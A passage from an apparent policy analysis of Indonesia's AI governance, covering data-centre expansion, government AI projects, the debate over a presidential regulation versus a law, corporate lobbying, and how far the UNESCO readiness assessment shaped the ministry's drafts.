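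Infrastructure has grown faster. Noer and Putra counted 196 data centres and reported a government target of raising their total capacity from 600 megawatts to 1,650 by the end of 2026. However, the government is concentrating new construction in special economic zones instead of spreading it across the country. One of the main sites, Nongsa Digital Park in Batam, is a 40-minute ferry ride from Singapore and attracts operators who find building in Singapore expensive or difficult.

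A data centre in Batam that mainly serves Singaporean demand does little for a startup in Makassar unless the startup can afford to rent computing power. It would still count as progress in a tally of data centres by province, because Batam is outside the capital. Discounted computing time for regional universities would address UNESCO's concern more directly than new buildings, and would probably cost less.

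The roadmap's early projects mostly use AI in government. Reuters reported plans to use it in Prabowo's free school meals programme to design regional menus, monitor kitchen hygiene and detect irregularities, and in health screening to analyse results. According to the draft, AI could raise GDP by 12 percent by 2030. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI at Bina Nusantara University, told Reuters that the government could use AI in its programmes with an organised roadmap, but execution so far was "all rhetoric".

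### Presidential regulation or law

Indonesian officials broadly agree that AI needs specific rules, but the rules' legal form and strictness are disputed. In June 2026, communications minister Meutya Hafid called specific AI rules urgent. Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) refers to "laws" in its headline, though the instruments nearing completion were presidential regulations. Less than two weeks later, the ministry stressed that its rules were meant to promote productive use of AI, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). The two aims are compatible, but they imply different approaches to sanctions.

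A presidential regulation is quicker because it does not need parliament's approval, but it cannot override a law such as the PDP Law, and under Indonesia's 2011 law on lawmaking it cannot create criminal penalties. A later president could also replace it without a vote. In September 2026, The Jakarta Post's *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* argued that executive orders and decrees alone are not enough for such a consequential technology. Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of the parliamentary commission responsible for communications, had also called for specific AI regulation to give the country a clear and adaptable legal framework, according to DPR RI.

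The government has partly accepted the newspaper's argument. Patria said in July that a comprehensive AI law would follow the presidential regulation and fit together with the PDP Law, the law on electronic transactions and planned cybersecurity legislation. The disagreement is about whether to wait for that law. Starting with a presidential regulation is sensible if a law would take years, since the alternative in the meantime is the circular, but a temporary measure could become permanent. Nandini described the circular as a way to fill a legal gap while the ministry prepared binding rules, and it was still serving that purpose almost three years later.

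Until the president signs, companies face no AI-specific reporting requirements and mostly govern their use of AI internally, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Seven ministries have issued a joint decree with guidelines on AI use. The government is also amending the Copyright Law to cover licences for training data and the status of works made with AI.

Businesses have tried to influence the outcome. Juwita reported in June that large US technology companies were pressuring the government. Wahyudi Djafar, a technology analyst who wrote parts of the roadmap regulation, told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft had contributed to the draft. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called for a transparent, risk-based framework and linked it to foreign investment and Indonesia's application to join the OECD.

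The lack of a sanctions regime suits these companies, but that doesn't show that they caused it. VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* reports that KORIKA also urged caution about sanctions. KORIKA's head, Hammam Riza, was one of the national experts on the UNESCO assessment. Companies that will have to follow the rules can give useful technical advice. The government could ease suspicion by publishing their submissions alongside the final text.

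### How far the report shaped these policies

In May 2024, before the assessment had any results, Kuntarto said the ministry would take the RAM into account. This is the best evidence that the assessment influenced policy, but it shows only that the ministry intended to use the results.

Nandini later gave other reasons for the ministry's decision to draft the two regulations. Nandini attributes the roadmap to the president's programme, changing demand for skills and the need to update the 2020 strategy after generative AI arrived, and the ethics regulation to the lack of systematic national guidelines. The explanation does not mention UNESCO or the RAM. Reuters, Mondaq, and Fitrianggraeni and Putri do not report any reference to the assessment in the drafts either, although a summary could easily leave one out.

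The ethics draft is close to UNESCO's first recommendation. Fitrianggraeni and Putri describe it as strengthening and formalising the values in the 2023 circular. But the ministry would probably have written something similar without the assessment. It had always intended the circular to be temporary, and Noer and Putra trace the draft's risk levels to the EU's AI Act and several of its principles to the ASEAN guide. A national agency was the most specific of the three recommendations, so creating one would have been better evidence of UNESCO's influence, but the ministry proposed a task force under its own minister instead.
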